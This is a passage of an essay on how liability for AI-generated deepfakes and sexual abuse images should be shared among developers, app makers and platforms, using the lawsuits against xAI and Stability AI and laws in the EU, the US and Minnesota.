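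Open-weight models are closer to Teflon. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, so the developer can't see prompts or block users. The developer can still choose the training data and safeguards before release.

The doctrine has little to do with the teacher's original case, because neither company built the other's system into its product. The user moved the clip from the generator to the platform. The two companies must rely on the general rules about causation and care.

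### The suit over a licensed app

On 16 March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers filed a proposed class action against xAI in a California federal court. Greenberg, in *Teenagers Sue Musk’s Grok Over Sexualised Deepfakes of Minors*, reports that one plaintiff learned late in 2025 that nude images of her were circulating on a Discord server. Police arrested the person who had made the images and found others of the other two plaintiffs and about 15 more girls, many from the same high school.

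According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), the perpetrator took some photographs from social media and persuaded one girl to send others. The perpetrator used a phone app to turn them into sexually explicit images and videos, distributed these on Discord, Telegram and the file-sharing service Mega, and traded them for abuse material showing other children. The material spread from person to person, so the case involves a user, a generator and an integrator but no ranker.

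The perpetrator used an unnamed app, not the Grok chatbot or X. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the plaintiffs relied on police information that the app ran on xAI's technology. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they allege that xAI licensed Grok to other companies, often abroad, which sold subscriptions to people who used it to make abuse material. They call this an attempt to "outsource the liability" for a dangerous tool. They did not sue the perpetrator or the app's maker.

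In three of their thirteen claims, the plaintiffs allege that xAI itself produced, distributed and possessed child sexual abuse material, so the suit does not treat the company mainly as a supplier of parts. They argue that an image generator refines random noise into a picture step by step, and that the user controls none of those steps after writing the prompt. If the pictures did come from xAI's servers, this is a serious argument, and the component-parts doctrine would matter only to the product claims. The company could answer that the perpetrator chose both the girl and the act.

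In July the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generator. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* quotes the new allegation that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The amended complaint proposes one class of victims against xAI, for images made with Grok, and another against Stability AI, for images made with apps built on its models (Lieff Cabraser). The Tennessee teenagers' claims now seem to depend largely on Stability AI. Neither the law firm's announcement nor the news coverage makes clear whether they still allege that the app also used Grok.

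It can be hard for a victim to find out which company's model made a picture. The girls had the images, an arrested perpetrator and help from the police, but four months later they named a different supplier. If the app's maker kept no records, even a court order might not reveal whose model it used.

The complaint against Stability AI concerns decisions the company made before release. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* cites a 2023 Stanford study that found child abuse images in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Version 1 came with a classifier meant to block such images, but other developers could make modified versions that bypassed it. For version 2, Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data. The plaintiffs allege that the company then loosened the restrictions because users complained, and that makers of "nudify" apps, which undress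 people in photographs, built on the resulting model.

Stability AI could argue that it never saw a prompt and that the app's maker chose to sell the app for abuse. That answers a complaint that it failed to stop a particular user. It is weaker against the complaint about training data, because a developer can filter data without knowing its customers, and the filtering protects people wherever the model is used. Someone could still retrain a filtered model on sexual images, so the plaintiffs would have to show that this app's maker would not have done so.

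Two more plaintiffs joined in July with claims about Grok itself. One is the Wyoming woman whose stepfather made thousands of images from a childhood photograph. The other says a classmate's adult relative used a photograph of her at her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14. Neither company answered the reporters' requests for comment. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether either company is liable.

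### Duties fixed by statute

Legislatures can give a firm duties without waiting for a court to decide who caused a harm. Article 25 of the EU's 2024 AI Act does this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on loans. A company becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system, with the main legal duties, if it puts its own brand on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Component suppliers must have a written agreement with the provider that covers this kind of help, although many free and open-source suppliers are exempt.

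Article 25 would not help the teacher, because neither video generators nor social media rankers are on the list of high-risk uses. It is still a useful model because it moves duties along the chain without letting them disappear. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk duties that Article 25 depends on, until December 2027 for most of the listed uses. The same agreement bans AI systems sold for making sexual images of people without their consent, or sold without reasonable safeguards against that use, and gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

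Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms that mainly carry users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The act covers realistic AI-made images as well as real ones. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements, and victims cannot sue under that part of the act. Knowingly publishing such an image is a separate crime.

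The platform's duty doesn't depend on who made the picture or how many views its ranker added, so the platform can't avoid that duty by blaming the user or the generator. But the act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it excludes most of the bikini pictures that Grok made, and the teacher's clip, which shows a theft or some other crime. The act also places no duty on a generator that only gives pictures to the person who requested them.

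Minnesota's law on nudification bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body part not visible in the original photograph, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). It took effect on 1 August 2026. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, and victims can sue for damages. Because the law covers both app makers and software developers, it could reach an app's maker and the company that supplied its model.

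xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. In September he refused a preliminary injunction too. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". On 2 October, however, a federal appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it reveals little about which side will win.

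Some of the criticism of the law is sound. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that it isn't limited to images made without consent and could cover people who edit photographs of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version but opposed the final one. xAI also objects that liability is strict, with no exemption for companies that take precautions. If a developer received a million abusive requests and refused 99.9 per cent of them, the other 1,000 could cost it $500 million. Under a negligence rule, it would be liable only if it could reasonably have refused more. An exemption for consent and a defence for developers with tested safeguards would meet most of these objections, and the law would still cover apps built to undress strangers in photographs.

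### What each view asks of each firm

The table extends the teacher's case to include an integrator, an app maker that built its product on the developer's generator. It lists what each view of responsibility would require of the three firms before or after the harm. A dagger marks a measure that several views support.

| | User alone | Foreseeable misuse | Shares | Each for the whole | No fixed total | Kind of contribution |
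|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's developer | Act on what it learns after release, including reports† | Refuse evident abuse†; mark its output†; act on reports† | Take the same care; keep logs† to prove its part was small | Take the same care; choose solvent customers; get indemnities† | Refuse evident abuse†, whatever the app or platform does | Never promote abuse; cut off known abusers after a report† |
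| Integrator | Act on what it learns about an account, including reports† | Leave the supplier's filter on†; add checks for its own users | Keep logs† of who chose which settings | Carry insurance; agree indemnities† | Refuse evident abuse† even if the supplier also has a filter | Never build or sell the app for abuse; pass on reports† |
| Ranker's operator | Limit spread after notice†, since the user's act came first | Limit spread after notice†; read provenance marks† | Keep view logs† to show what ranking added | Limit spread after notice†, or risk paying the user's part | Limit spread after notice†, even if other platforms show the clip | Stop recommending a clip it knows is false† |

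Section 230 would shield many American ranker operators from paying damages if they neglected the measures in the last row. The duties in the "user alone" column concern a firm's own later conduct, because Hart and Honoré's rule would otherwise free the developer of responsibility. The view that each contributor pays a share supports the same precautions as the other views but gives developers the weakest reason to adopt them, since a malicious user will bear most of the fault anyway.

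### What the shared measures cost and whether they work

Refusing clearly abusive requests is the measure with the best evidence. After the January restrictions, most of Grok's pictures of people in minimal clothing disappeared within days. When NPR's reporters asked Google's and OpenAI's chatbots this summer to put a woman in a bikini, both refused (WHYY). The same report cites research in which a later version of Stable Diffusion produced a higher proportion of sexual content than the filtered version 2.

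Refusals can also drive customers away. Version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and some users called its filter censorship. A careful developer can therefore lose business to a careless one, which is a good argument for a legal duty that applies to both. Filters block some harmless requests, and determined users reword their prompts to get past them. A sensible developer will refuse obvious cases, such as requests to undress a stranger, and accept that it will miss some subtle ones.

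A provenance mark identifies a picture or video as AI-made. The developer can attach a signed record to the file or hide a watermark in the image. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required output from AI generators to carry machine-readable marks, with a short grace period for systems already on sale. Marking takes the developer little effort, but the mark is useless if the platform discards it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see this.

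Hidden marks are harder to lose by accident, but a user can remove them deliberately. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how adding noise to a picture and having another model redraw it destroyed several kinds of hidden mark. A mark would help the teacher most if her enemy didn't bother to remove it, because her school might not have dismissed her over a clip labelled as AI-made. Marks do little for a woman whose photograph someone has altered to make her appear nude, since viewers often know that the picture is fake. A mark that identified the user would help victims more, but it could also expose a dissident who makes satirical clips.

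Passing a report to another firm takes few resources and can stop abuse that one firm sees only in part. In a trial of Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child abuse, Mega passed on web addresses that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. But reports need to contain useful information. xAI says it made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, suspended 52,222 accounts and contributed to at least 244 arrests (TechSpot). The plaintiffs say that by early 2026 the centre had found 90 per cent of xAI's reports unusable because they left out the information needed to find the user (Lieff Cabraser). The centre says that many companies send reports without enough information because the law doesn't require it.

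No clearing house like the American centre receives reports of fakes of adults from every firm. A platform that receives the teacher's complaint could ask the developer whether its generator made the clip, and the developer could then check the account. A false accusation could follow an innocent user from service to service, so each firm should check a report before acting on it and let the user appeal.

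Logs make the other measures possible. The developer needs to record the prompt, the account and the output, the integrator needs to record its settings, and the platform needs to record the source of each view. These logs help only if the firm hands them over, and according to the complaint, xAI's silence in the Wyoming case delayed investigators by weeks. Logs also put ordinary users at risk, because their private prompts can leak or draw police attention. A fixed retention period, with longer storage only for accounts that someone has reported, would lower that risk, though some victims would complain after the logs were deleted. Developers of open-weight models can't log use at all, so the duty falls on whoever runs the model.

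After a credible complaint, a platform can stop recommending a clip while somebody checks it. This is less drastic than deleting the clip, because anyone who looks for it can still find it. The experiment with AI-made nude pictures showed that X could act on a copyright complaint within about a day, so speed is mainly a matter of priorities. The danger is that powerful people will complain about true reports. A time limit on the pause would prevent most of that harm. The limit could perhaps be the 48 hours that American law already uses for removing intimate images, although two days is a long time for a news story.

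Indemnity contracts are the least useful measure. They move money between firms after the harm, and they don't protect the victim if the firm that promised to pay has no money. A small app maker abroad is unlikely to be able to cover a large developer's liability, and the same is usually true of the malicious user. An indemnity can still help if it makes the developer check that an app maker is solvent, insured and honest about its business before selling it access. The contract should also require the app maker to take precautions, such as keeping the filter on and answering abuse reports within a day.

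### Whether separate firms should owe less than one

Suppose one careless company had owned both the generator and the ranker in the teacher's case, with the $100,000 loss and everything else unchanged. Any difference between its total bill and the combined bill of two separate firms would come only from how the owners arranged their business.

| Rule | One company pays | Two separate firms pay together |
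|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares | $47,500 | $60,000 |
| Shares weighted 80 for the user and 20 for the companies | $19,000 | $17,230 |
| Joint liability, user insolvent, causes separated | $95,000 | $95,000 |

Under the plain Shapley formula, if one company owns both the generator and the ranker, it and the user are the only contributors. The company adds $95,000 if it joins after the user and nothing if it joins first, so it pays the average, $47,500. Two separate firms together pay more because the formula counts each as a contributor, so the malicious user pays less merely because the components have different owners. With weighted shares, separate ownership instead saves the companies a little. Only joint liability gives the same result whether the components have one owner or two, which is a strong point in its favour.

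Thresholds make the problem worse. In Texas, a company that a jury found 60 per cent at fault would owe the whole $100,000. If the same business were split into two firms, each 30 per cent at fault, both would fall below the 50 per cent threshold and owe $30,000 each. If the user were insolvent, the teacher would be left $40,000 short. A business could plan for this by putting its generator in one company, its app in another and its money in a third.

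Kaiserman's account of the pie fallacy explains why splitting the work among several firms shouldn't reduce any one developer's blame. Whether a developer should have had a filter depends on what it knew and could do, so a missing filter is no less its fault when another firm is involved.

Developers who supply one component can ask what a careful firm running the whole pipeline would do. When the teacher complained about the clip, that firm would look up the account that made it, find the prompt and stop recommending the clip. Two firms could do the same with one message and a short delay, so being separate is a poor excuse for doing nothing. They can reasonably refuse to follow every clip from the generator across every platform, because that would take two firms far more work than one and expose a great deal of private material. A single owner won't necessarily act as the careful firm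 would. X's risk reports, for example, leave out Grok.

Splitting a pipeline can properly reduce what one firm has to do, as it did for DuPont, if another firm takes over the task. California's Supreme Court set a sensible condition on this in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case. A supplier could leave it to its buyer to warn the people at risk only if it actually relied on the buyer to do so and had good reason to. Under the same condition, an AI developer could leave prompt checking to a hospital software firm with its own safety staff, but not to an anonymous app whose advertisements show women's clothes being removed.

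The hardest case is a developer that gives up control of its model by releasing the weights. Nobody can then withdraw the model, and the people who run it may be impossible to find, so the total amount of care in the chain can fall. Open release also lets small firms and researchers use and inspect a model they could never afford to build. An assessment of reasonable care should include both those benefits and the harm that training-data filters could have prevented. But a developer that knew it could not see or stop misuse after release had more reason to take precautions beforehand.
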